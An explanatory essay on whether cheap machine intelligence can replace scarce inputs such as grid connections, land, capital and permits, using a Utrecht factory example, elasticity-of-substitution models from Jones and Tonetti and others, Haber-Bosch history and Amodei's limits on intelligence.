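# Can Cheap Machine Intelligence Replace Capital, Energy, Land and Institutional Access, and Who Gains Power If It Cannot?

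## What does it mean for cheap intelligence to replace other inputs?

Economists call anything a producer uses to make something an input, such as labour, machines, energy, land or a permit. Machine intelligence, the cognitive work that AI systems do, has become an input because firms and individuals now buy it by the unit, much as they buy electricity. Its price is falling fast, while the prices of land, electrical transformers and building permits are not. Turning an idea into a physical product almost always requires some of these, and somebody already owns or controls them. Working out how far plentiful intelligence can replace them, and who gains income and power where it cannot, requires both economic theory and evidence.

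A woman who wants to open an insulating panel factory in the Dutch province of Utrecht could pay a few euros a day for AI advice as good as that of an experienced engineer, a planning lawyer and an accountant. She would still need a site, a power connection, machines, credit and a permit.

Better thinking gets her part of the way to land, equipment, a loan and a permit. An AI system can search zoning maps and listings for a plot she would have missed, or design a production line that fits on a smaller one, but it cannot give her land that someone else occupies. It can compare suppliers and find a second-hand press, but someone must have built the press and must agree to sell it. It can also write a sound business plan, which may win a loan that a poor plan would lose, though the bank still holds the money and makes the decision. Once every applicant has an equally good plan, hers no longer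 sets her apart. The limit is clearest with the permit, because software can produce a complete and correct application overnight, but the municipality still controls when it decides.

The power connection is probably her worst problem, because the Dutch grid is full in many places at busy hours. In December 2025, 14,000 businesses were waiting for a new or larger connection, according to the Dutch Chamber of Commerce guide *How to deal with grid congestion* (Kuipers, 2025). The grid operators' association, which counts requests instead of businesses, had 15,154 requests on the regional waiting lists at the end of 2025 and nearly 15,500 at the end of June 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wachtlijsten stroomaansluiting bedrijven lopen op*.

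Intelligence does help firms cope with grid congestion. Kuipers advises them to move consumption to quiet hours, cut waste, install batteries, share capacity with neighbours, or sign a contract under which their use adjusts to the state of the grid. *Groei wachtlijsten voor netaansluiting vlakt af; nog werk aan de winkel* (2026), from the Dutch renewable energy association NVDE, likewise argues that the grid has room during many hours and that flexible firms can grow despite congestion. All of this is planning and control, the kind of work AI systems do cheaply. Nearly 1,700 requests left the waiting list in the first half of 2026, and the grid operators credit smarter use with opening up room in a growing number of places. Yet the list still grew by more than 300, so roughly 2,000 new requests must have joined it in the same six months.

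A better application does not move her up the queue either, because grid operators normally serve whoever applied first. Rules that the Dutch competition and markets regulator brought into force in January 2026 let some groups in congested areas ask to go ahead of the rest, but a panel factory is not in any of them. *Priority during power grid shortage*, published by RVO on behalf of the Dutch government, lists the groups as organisations that free up capacity for others, for instance by storing energy; police, defence and emergency care; and basic needs such as housing and schools.

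### The falling price of AI performance

If good advice were still expensive, her situation would be rare, because the cost of engineers and lawyers would stop many such projects before they reached the grid operator. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated how quickly that barrier is disappearing. They tracked the lowest cost at which any available model could reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests covering mathematics, hard science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, leaving 53% of the original after one quarter and about 8% (0.53⁴) after four, a 13-fold fall in a year.

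Roodman and Bye's main example is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question, some 725 times less. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

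Other measurements show slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from MIT, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models and found a quality-adjusted decline of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length and the number of tokens they use (the units of text by which providers bill) has grown faster than the price per token has dropped.

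Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different prices. Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which a buyer who shops around can get. Zhu tracks what providers across the market charge, including both bargains and poor deals. The estimates are also uncertain. When Zhu excluded benchmarks suspected of having leaked into training data, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift relative to the total of 0.73. Some current prices may also be below cost because investors have been covering AI companies' losses, as Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. The safest reading is that the price of answering a question of fixed difficulty is falling steeply, while the price of a whole job, done by a system that thinks for longer than last year's did, may hardly change. The first matters more for the factory founder, because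 her questions about zoning and oven design are no harder than they were last year.

The price of machine intelligence will not fall to zero, because producing it takes electricity and compute, meaning chips and the data centres that run them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The cost of training the most advanced models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, even as older capabilities have become cheaper, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", but in the same appearance he proposed selling it by the meter, like water, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*.

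Data centres face the same difficulties as the founder. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported that shortages of equipment and skilled labour, together with local opposition, threaten even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies. "Abundant" intelligence therefore means intelligence that is plentiful and cheap per unit, but whose price still depends on chips, power and building land.

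### Substitutes, complements and rent

Two inputs are substitutes when one can replace the other. Software that runs the founder's ovens at night, when the grid has spare capacity, replaces part of a larger grid connection. Two inputs are complements when production needs them together, as an oven needs both a design and electricity. The same two inputs can be substitutes at one point and complements at another. Good scheduling may replace the last fifth of the power she asked for, but it can't heat an oven that has no power at all. A bottleneck is an input that limits total output however much of the others there is.

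Whether intelligence substitutes for other inputs or complements them determines how income is divided. If it substitutes for them, producers replace them with so much of it that its share of income grows even as its price falls. If it complements them, a growing share goes to the owners of the inputs that remain scarce. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is above one for substitutes and below one for complements. Suppose a factory costs €10 million, of which design, legal work and planning make up €2 million. If that work became free and nothing else changed, the factory would still cost €8 million. Any further saving would have to come from using intelligence to reduce the steel, floor space or power the factory needs, or to find cheaper sources of them.

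Rent is income beyond what it takes to bring an input into use. Suppose an empty workshop in Utrecht already has a high-capacity electricity connection that passes to whoever buys the building. The connection cost its owner no more than it would have ten years ago, but because thousands of firms are waiting for one, a buyer will pay extra for it, and that extra is rent. Rent is harder to isolate in real prices. pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) reports a 79% rise in American transformer prices. Part of that rise presumably covers more expensive materials and new factories, and part is rent that makers earn for having capacity when others do not.

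Effective power is the ability to get one's way when others resist, and a person can gain income without it or hold it without gaining income. The workshop's owner may grow rich from the connection and still have no power over a founder who can find another building. The officials who wrote the order of priority for the Dutch grid earn no rent from it, but they determine which projects go ahead of hers.

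### Four inputs compared

Capital here means machines, buildings and chips, and the finance that pays for them. Institutional access means that courts, regulators, banks, professions and other organisations recognise a person or firm and allow them to act. An input is reproducible if investment can increase its supply, as with factories, and fixed if investment can increase its supply little or not at all, as with land in a particular place. An input is rival if only one party can use it at a time. The file that contains a trained AI model is not rival, because any number of firms can run copies of it at once, but the chips that run each copy are rival. An asset is legally allocated if the law or an official body decides who holds it, as with licences, patents, building permits and Dutch grid connections.

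| Input | Can investment make more of it? | Can two parties use it at once? | Who decides who gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Yes, though specialised equipment can take years | No, for a given machine or sum of money | Owners, sellers and lenders, mostly by price |
| Energy | Yes, but lines and connections come slowly | No, for a given megawatt at a given moment | Suppliers by price; grid operators under official rules for connections |
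| Land | Hardly, in a given place; taller buildings stretch it | No, for a given floor or field | Owners by price; planning authorities for what may stand on it |
| Institutional access | Not directly; an authority can grant more | Sometimes: many firms can hold the same kind of licence, but only one gets a particular grid slot | Officials, courts, banks and professional bodies |

In practice the rows overlap. The founder's missing connection looks like a shortage of energy, but a good part of the problem is land and permission, because the delay comes from expanding the grid rather than generating the electricity. NVDE writes that permits and the search for space now often take eight years, against a target of two years for talks and two for construction. The association campaigns for faster expansion and so has reason to stress the delay, but it also reports the grid operators' admission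 that they built less of the medium-voltage grid than they expected, partly because of long permit procedures and the difficulty of fitting equipment into the landscape.

Another part is machines, such as large electrical transformers, whose delivery times have more than doubled since 2019, according to BloombergNEF data reported by pv magazine. Manufacturers can build more plants, and Hitachi Energy is investing $1.5 billion in its transformer business, but one of its executives said the specialised equipment for such a plant can take two to four years to procure. New engineers need training in designs that differ from project to project, and the steel for transformer cores is hard to secure. Some manufacturers hold back because demand was flat for a decade, factories closed, and they suspect the present boom will pass. AI could plausibly shorten the design work and the training, but it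 does much less for a firm that doubts it will still have customers in ten years.

### Three views of what follows

One view is that intelligence will end the other scarcities. Tomas Pueyo argues in the newsletter Uncharted Territories that everything people buy comes down to land, raw materials, energy and human work, and that human ingenuity has already made each of these less scarce. For example, an hour of light took five hours of work in 1800 and takes less than a second today. On this account, the underlying shortage was of intelligence, and enough of it would make energy nearly free, let people make rare elements from common ones, and make uninhabitable places habitable.

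The opposing view is that cheap intelligence makes the owners of other inputs richer and more powerful. In a 2023 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that when one input becomes plentiful, the others become relatively scarce and so more valuable. He expected land to rise in value and capital, electricity and quick permits to matter more, because there would be many more good ideas to carry out. Cowen wrote about value and policy, while the essay "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI" applies similar reasoning to power.

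Others expect different inputs to become scarce, and some current owners to lose their position as a result. They consider the word "capital" too broad, because it covers both a chip plant and a shopping centre, and cheap intelligence may raise the value of one while ruining the other. Wealth and influence would then pass to whoever controls the next scarce input, and people whose advantage was that they could afford the best lawyers and analysts would lose it.

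## How do economists tell whether one input can replace another?

How far each of these views is right depends on the elasticity of substitution between machine intelligence and the inputs it works with. Economists estimate it from how firms respond when one input becomes cheaper relative to another. If an input's relative price falls by 1%, firms use about 0.5% more of it relative to the other input when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 2% more when it is 2. These estimates are uncertain because technology changes in the same years as prices do, and both affect what firms buy.

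### Multiplying intelligence by a thousand

A production function is a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Economists often use a version that keeps the elasticity the same however much of each input there is. For machine intelligence and one scarce input, it is:

Y = (0.5 I^r + 0.5 S^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, I is the amount of machine intelligence and S is the amount of the scarce input, such as factory space with a power connection. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The exponent r depends only on σ, and is negative when σ is below one and positive when it is above one. The two halves are weights that give each input half of all income at the start, when I, S and Y all equal 1. If σ is exactly one, r is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the value it approaches as σ nears one, the square root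 of I × S.

Suppose I rises to 1,000 while S stays at 1. With σ at 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or 1.998. Another thousandfold increase in I would bring output only slightly closer to 2, because the term for S would not change. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, so S's share of income is 0.5 S^r divided by the sum in the brackets, here 0.5/0.5005, or 99.9%.

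| σ | Output (1 at the start) | Share of income going to S | Income of S (0.5 at the start) | Fall in the price of I relative to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1 | 31.6 | 50% | 15.8 | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 266 | 3% | 8.2 | 32-fold |

The shares differ because the price of intelligence relative to S has to fall by different amounts. With σ at 0.5, it must fall a millionfold before firms use a thousand times as much intelligence per unit of S, so their spending on intelligence falls a thousandfold relative to their spending on S. With σ at 2, a 32-fold fall in price produces the same increase in use, and relative spending rises 32-fold.

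The owners of S can receive a larger share of income and still earn less. When σ is 0.5, they receive almost all income, but output grows so little that their income only quadruples. When σ is 2, their income rises 16-fold even though their share drops to 3%. In this example, a landowner would be better off if intelligence could largely replace land than if it were nearly useless without land.

Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, who found that the price of intelligence sold to businesses had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Use does not necessarily rise by the same factor. With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold fall in the relative price would raise use relative to S only 32-fold. Output would still increase by 94%, which is most of the gain available, so further price falls would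 add little.

### Tasks as weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same formula to tasks. Within a task, they treat people and machines as perfect substitutes, so whichever is cheaper does the work. Across tasks, they set σ at 0.3, which makes every task essential. In their model, if firms could complete every task but one in unlimited amounts, total output would still be finite, because it would equal the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

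The idea goes back to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) recounts that the model was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold had made a rubber seal brittle. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

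Jones and Tonetti examined productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 to find out how much weak links had mattered. Productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain, was 1.2% a year. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. These estimates put the automated share of tasks at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

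They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour is most expensive. From this they inferred that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Machines received on average 35% of income over the period, so their faster improvement added about 1.3 points a year (0.35 × 3.6), slightly more than the measured growth. Everything else combined subtracted about 0.1 points.

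Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become like the abundant input in the first row of the table, getting better at work that no longer limited output. Their share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%, and at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from putting machines to work on more tasks rather than from improving them at the tasks they already did in 1950.

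The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They put the machines' advantage at five points or more in every sector in that draft, but at three in the March version. The historical confirmation of their theoretical argument depends on these numbers, although the argument itself does not.

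### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti extended the model so that automation produces new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They used it to simulate the future under two assumptions.

In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people's incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. The January draft put this gain at 19%. Whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever makes almost no difference for 75 years, because the economy is so far from either outcome.

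In the other scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and slides Jones presented in May 2026 show it reaching 13%. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. In that case, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

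Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves something out. It includes labour and capital but does not treat land and energy as separate inputs, and investment can always produce more capital. Once machines do every task, nothing in the equations is scarce, although a real economy would still need land for the machines and energy to run them. We can therefore learn from the simulations about human labour as a bottleneck, but little about the bottlenecks that would remain after it.

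### What unlimited software would be worth

The same formula also gives the value of making one kind of work free and unlimited. We can divide all tasks into those that become unlimited, U, and the rest, X, so that Y^r = aX^r + bU^r, where a and b are weights. If U earns a share s of income at the start, X earns 1 − s, which equals aX^r/Y^r, the same form as the share of S above.

With σ below one, r is negative, so U^r shrinks to zero as U grows without limit. If Z is output afterwards, Z^r = aX^r. Dividing both sides by the original Y^r gives (Z/Y)^r = 1 − s, and therefore:

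Z/Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

In the earlier example, s was one half and σ was 0.5, so the formula gives the ceiling of 2. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, because Jones and Tonetti assume it earns half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
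| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones's often-repeated figure that infinite software would make Americans only 2% richer assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The figure for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti report as 18%, assumes σ = 0.3. Quoting the two together makes automating cognitive work look less valuable, relative to software, than it would if both figures used the same σ. Conversable Economist's summary of the published version of Jones's essay gives a 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour, but describes that labour as half of all inputs. With that share, the gain would be 19% only if σ were about 0.2.

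The gains are also small because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the accountants and programmers whose work has become free do not take up anything else. If all the inputs to cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks and be just as productive there, those tasks would have one and a half times their former inputs, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. That figure is too high, because a programmer would need time to retrain as an electrician, as well as tools and a building to work in. The true gain is probably between the two figures, and closer to 78% over time as people retrain.

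### What the measurements show

Computers are a natural test because they became plentiful before AI did. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) explained that firms bought vastly more computing power, but its price fell even faster. An elasticity of substitution below one would produce this decline.

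When σ is below one, falling prices reduce an input's share, but new uses increase it. The share rose earlier because new uses had the larger effect for several years, and the same may be true of AI now. The series comes from data published in 2024, so it does not cover the data-centre spending of the past two years.

Most direct estimates concern capital and labour, and a review by Knoblach and colleagues covers 2,419 of them. According to Jones and Tonetti, estimates in this literature are almost always below one. They cite a meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and a range of 0.4 to 0.5 from Young's 2025 study, which also accounts for the materials and services that firms buy from each other.

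Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms shift towards products and methods that involve fewer labour-intensive tasks, and they also hand some tasks over to machines. The measured elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, whereas σ, the elasticity between tasks, includes only the first. This reasoning is sound within their model, but it means that economists infer σ rather than observe it.

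*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher elasticity between tasks, 0.5. That value goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and the paper notes that published estimates fall on both sides of one. Jones also co-wrote the paper that uses 0.3, so his own work does not settle on one value.

Economists have only recently begun to measure AI as a separate input. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, builds a price index for AI chips that adjusts for performance. The index fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024. The stock of AI hardware, also adjusted for performance, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. If prices fell at their 2013–2024 average rate over those six years, the stock's value at current prices rose roughly sixfold,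 so the quantity of hardware was still growing faster than its price was falling.

Luduvice and Pinheiro then chose the parameters of a production function to match data on wages, labour's share of income and the returns on different kinds of capital. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and a bundle of skilled labour and equipment, which makes them weak complements. AI's weight in production is about 2.4%. In their model, halving the price of AI raises output by about 1%. Doubling AI's weight in the model without making it cheaper lowers output by about 1.9%, because firms then rely on an input they have very little of.

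The difference between an elasticity of 0.3 and one of 0.89 matters far more than the fact that both are below one. In the formula for unlimited work, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is 0.43 at the lower value and 8.1 at the higher one. Making a third of the economy's work unlimited would therefore raise output by 19% at the lower value and about 27-fold at the higher one. The second figure is not a forecast, since Luduvice and Pinheiro measured something other than an elasticity between tasks, and did so while AI was a tiny part of the economy. But calling inputs "complements", which means only that the elasticity is below one, leaves open whether free intelligence would barely change the economy or transform it.

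### Whether past elasticities apply to AI

According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Much of the disagreement about the economy is over whether how earlier machines affected it is a guide to what AI would do.

Critics point out that looms, tractors and spreadsheets each did one kind of work, whereas AI systems learn across many. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that this generality broke the old trend about a decade ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the break. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) similarly objects to treating the model's parameters as fixed. AI may help scientists combine earlier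 work and choose better experiments, which would also change the rate at which research produces ideas.

Jones replies that electricity, semiconductors and the internet were also general technologies, and American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year through all of them. That record is a good reason not to expect rapid growth merely because a technology is impressive. It is weaker evidence about a technology that can make decisions as well as calculate, because people kept the tasks that required judgement in every earlier case. Jones and Tonetti's second simulation is a better answer because it drops the assumption that AI will resemble the average past machine, though growth in it still takes decades to explode.

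Another objection is that the model has a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed 75 years ago, which rules out data entry and computer repair. They answer that seemingly new tasks are usually new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They add that when tasks are complements, an extra task is another potential weak link that could easily reduce output. They also tried a version in which firms invent new goods that require new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions but required much more complicated mathematics.

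The answer works well for farming but less well for consumers, who can change what they buy. If care and construction stay expensive while AI creates attractive products that need little of either, people may shift some of their spending to those products. How much they shift depends on how readily they accept a film or an online tutoring course in place of a larger flat. Past spending on housing and health care suggests they are somewhat reluctant to make such swaps.

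A measured elasticity may also fail to hold when quantities change a thousandfold, because researchers estimate elasticities from past changes, which were mostly small. Scheduling software might replace at most a fifth of the Utrecht founder's power. An economist who studied factories that had cut their power use by 5% or 10% would find that software replaces power easily. If the economist extrapolated from that result, they would predict factories that need almost no electricity, even though output per unit of power can never rise by more than a quarter. An estimate can also understate substitution, because a firm that seems unable to do without an input over a few years may redesign its product or building over twenty and need much less of it.

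Economists hold σ constant because it makes the model solvable and the assumptions easy to inspect, and then they test other values. They do not claim that σ stays constant over such large changes. Jones and Tonetti also include part of the adjustment that critics want. In their model, firms hand more tasks to machines as wages rise, which makes capital a better substitute for labour than the fixed σ alone would. None of this identifies the right σ for a thousandfold change, and no existing data could. Any single number from these models is best treated as an illustration of what its σ implies.

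Coey also gives two reasons why the shortage of human labour could ease sooner than Jones and Tonetti's model implies. The model assumes that new ideas improve all tasks together, but inventors and investors would concentrate on a weak link because it is the most profitable thing to fix. AI systems may also act as additional workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of with population. Coey concedes that it is much easier to propose these extensions to the model than to build them, and until someone does, nobody can say how much faster growth would be.

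Three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues give some indication of how much the results depend on assumptions other than the elasticity. All three keep σ at 0.5 but vary how much work AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity. Displaced workers can move to other occupations, though slowly. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The scenarios exclude rapid progress in robotics and do not distinguish chips from other capital, so they test only part of the critics' argument.

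Bayesian Investor accepts much of the framework and mainly disagrees about when robots will match people at general physical work. He expects this around 2030, while Jones's slower calibration implies the 2040s or later. With the earlier date, he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that once people are no longer the bottleneck, the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use stops mattering, and the remaining limits will be things like energy.

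The existing estimates help little with those limits. They describe how capital replaces labour, how occupations replace one another, or how AI chips combine with skilled staff and their equipment. Nobody in this literature has measured how well intelligence replaces a hectare of land, a megawatt of power or a building permit. The answer for each depends on what people use the input for, and on how many of those uses could be met in some other way through better design, planning or invention.

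## In what ways can intelligence make up for a missing input?

Someone who lacks an input can use less of it, invent a replacement, produce more of it, get it from whoever has it, or change or evade the rule that decides who may have it. Better thinking can help with all five, but each works only under certain conditions, and they have very different consequences for the input's current owners.

### Five routes

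A firm can make do with less of an input when it currently uses well more than the job requires. If the ovens in the Utrecht panel factory waste 30% of their electricity, a good engineer, human or artificial, can cut the founder's electricity use for the ovens by at most 30%. The first savings are usually the easiest, so an adviser who is twice as clever does not save twice as much.

Inventing a replacement works when buyers want what the input does rather than the input itself. A farmer who buys nitrate wants nitrogen that plants can absorb, and does not care whether it comes from a mine or a factory. Crops also need phosphorus, but no other element can do what it does in a living cell. Invention also cannot provide a substitute for a buyer who wants a house on one particular canal.

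Producing more of a missing input works when investment can increase its supply and everything needed to produce it is available. Often this shifts the shortage to another input instead of ending it. Even with excellent designs, a grid can't be expanded until more transformers are available, and those can't be made until new factories are built.

Getting an input from its owner, by trade, employment or persuasion, works when the owner is willing and the other side has something to offer. An AI system could find a warehouse in Utrecht that uses only half of a large grid connection, work out what the spare half is worth to both parties and draft a contract. If the founder has no money, she might run her ovens as the warehouse owner's employee. This can be very useful, since power that nobody was using now makes panels. But there is no more of the input than before, and the owner still holds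 it, collects the payment and decides whether to renew. It is therefore no replacement at all. If every firm has an equally good negotiator, the main result may be a higher price. (People can also seize an input by force, which depends on much besides intelligence.)

Changing a rule relieves a shortage if the rule causes it and someone with authority agrees to the change. A city that limits taxi licences can quickly double the number at almost no cost. The Dutch regulator could add panel factories to its priority list just as easily, but that would only move the founder ahead of somebody else, because there would still be too few cables and substations. Evading a rule requires a gap that the authority leaves open, or a move to a place where the rule does not apply. An AI system that finds such gaps for applicants can also find them for the authority, which can then close them.

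The owner of a scarce input loses rent when other people learn to use less of it, replace it or produce more of it, but gains when they become better at putting it to use and bid against each other for it. Anyone who predicts that AI will get round a shortage should therefore specify how, because the method affects whether the present owners become richer or poorer.

### When a high price steers invention

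The British economist John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of that input in particular. Wilfred Salter, an Australian economist, objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total costs, so a pound saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a pound saved on an expensive one.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models inventors who work on whatever promises the most profit. Goods made with a scarce input sell at high prices, which makes it profitable to invent things that raise that input's productivity. But an abundant input has more users, so inventions for it have a larger market. The price effect is stronger when the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is below one, so inventors concentrate on the scarce input, while above one the market effect is stronger and they concentrate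 on the abundant input.

Inventors' responses can have a large effect without ending the scarcity. In the earlier example, machine intelligence increases a thousandfold, the scarce input S stays fixed and σ is 0.5. If technology doesn't change, the price of S relative to intelligence rises a millionfold. In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, it rises by a factor of 1,000^(2 − σ), or about 32,000, after inventors respond. S then receives 97% of income instead of 99.9%.

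The long-run elasticity in this version of the model is 1/(2 − σ), or 0.67 here. That is higher than 0.5 but still below one, as it is whenever σ starts below one. Inventions that make each hectare or megawatt more productive can therefore ease a shortage, but they never turn complements into substitutes. That requires a way of making the product without the input, which would change the production function itself. A high price gives people a reason to spend decades looking for one, and cheap AI lowers the cost of the search, but such a method may not exist.

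### Nitrogen from the air

Nitrogen fertiliser can be made from air, but chemists first had to discover how. Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, which crops cannot use in that form. Farmers used to grow clover, which adds usable nitrogen to the soil, or buy nitrate from the Chilean desert. Europe and the United States imported about half a million tons of this nitrate a year for farming in the early twentieth century, according to EBSCO. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the deposits would run out and wheat harvests would fall short, and he urged other chemists to make fertiliser from the air. The expected shortage, as well as the current price, gave them a reason to try.

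Fritz Haber worked out in his Karlsruhe laboratory how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. From 1908 a team under Carl Bosch at the chemical company BASF scaled up the process, and its first plant opened at Oppau in 1913, according to BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*. Chile's nitrate exporters lost most of their market over the following decades. The world now produces about 180 million tons of ammonia a year, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*.

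Nitrogen came free from the air, but producers had to pay for hydrogen, and each ton of ammonia contains about 176 kg of it. In the early decades, according to BASF, large numbers of workers prepared beds of glowing coke and passed steam over them to make hydrogen. Plants now use natural gas as both raw material and fuel, and it accounts for most of the production cost. The reaction in BASF's newer plant takes place above 400 degrees Celsius and 150 times atmospheric pressure, in a reactor with steel walls 15 centimetres thick. The steel has to be a special alloy because hydrogen under pressure damages ordinary grades.

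Global Mining Review calls the process a "scientific workaround" to a natural limit, which is fair, though the workaround needs inputs of its own. It replaced a mineral that came mostly from one desert in Chile with coke, gas, steel and engineering that many countries could supply. Farmers' dependence shifted largely from Chile to fuel suppliers.

They also came to depend on whoever had the plants and the patents. Many producers can use the same chemical formula at once, but they needed the patent owner's permission. After the First World War, France proposed closing the works at Oppau and Leuna, and Bosch kept them open only by letting the French use the ammonia patent, according to heise online.

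This success does not generalise to every scarce input, because a replacement can exist for years without being cheap enough to compete with the original. The same German industry later applied its high-pressure methods to making petrol from coal. The chemistry worked, but the cost was many times what the companies could afford, and they went ahead under a contract with the government in 1933.

### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

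In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to work out which inputs would hold back very capable AI. He imagines systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work 10 to 100 times faster than people and run as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that such systems would solve everything within days and the idea that they would hardly matter.

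Amodei starts with a standard economic concept, the marginal return to an input, which means what one more unit of it adds. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. He proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that limit how much or how quickly it helps, and gives examples of how intelligence might get around some of them.

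| Limiting factor | Example | Way round it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists have more theories than results to test them with | A larger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Little for chaotic systems; better measuring tools help in biology |
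| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials, and people's habits | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy | None |

These workarounds are mostly the routes already described. The laboratory method replaces a missing input, the accelerator produces more of what is missing, and moving to another jurisdiction evades a rule. Amodei expects other inputs to limit intelligence severely at first and less over time, although some limits would never disappear.

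He applies this mainly to biology, his former research field. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. He notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

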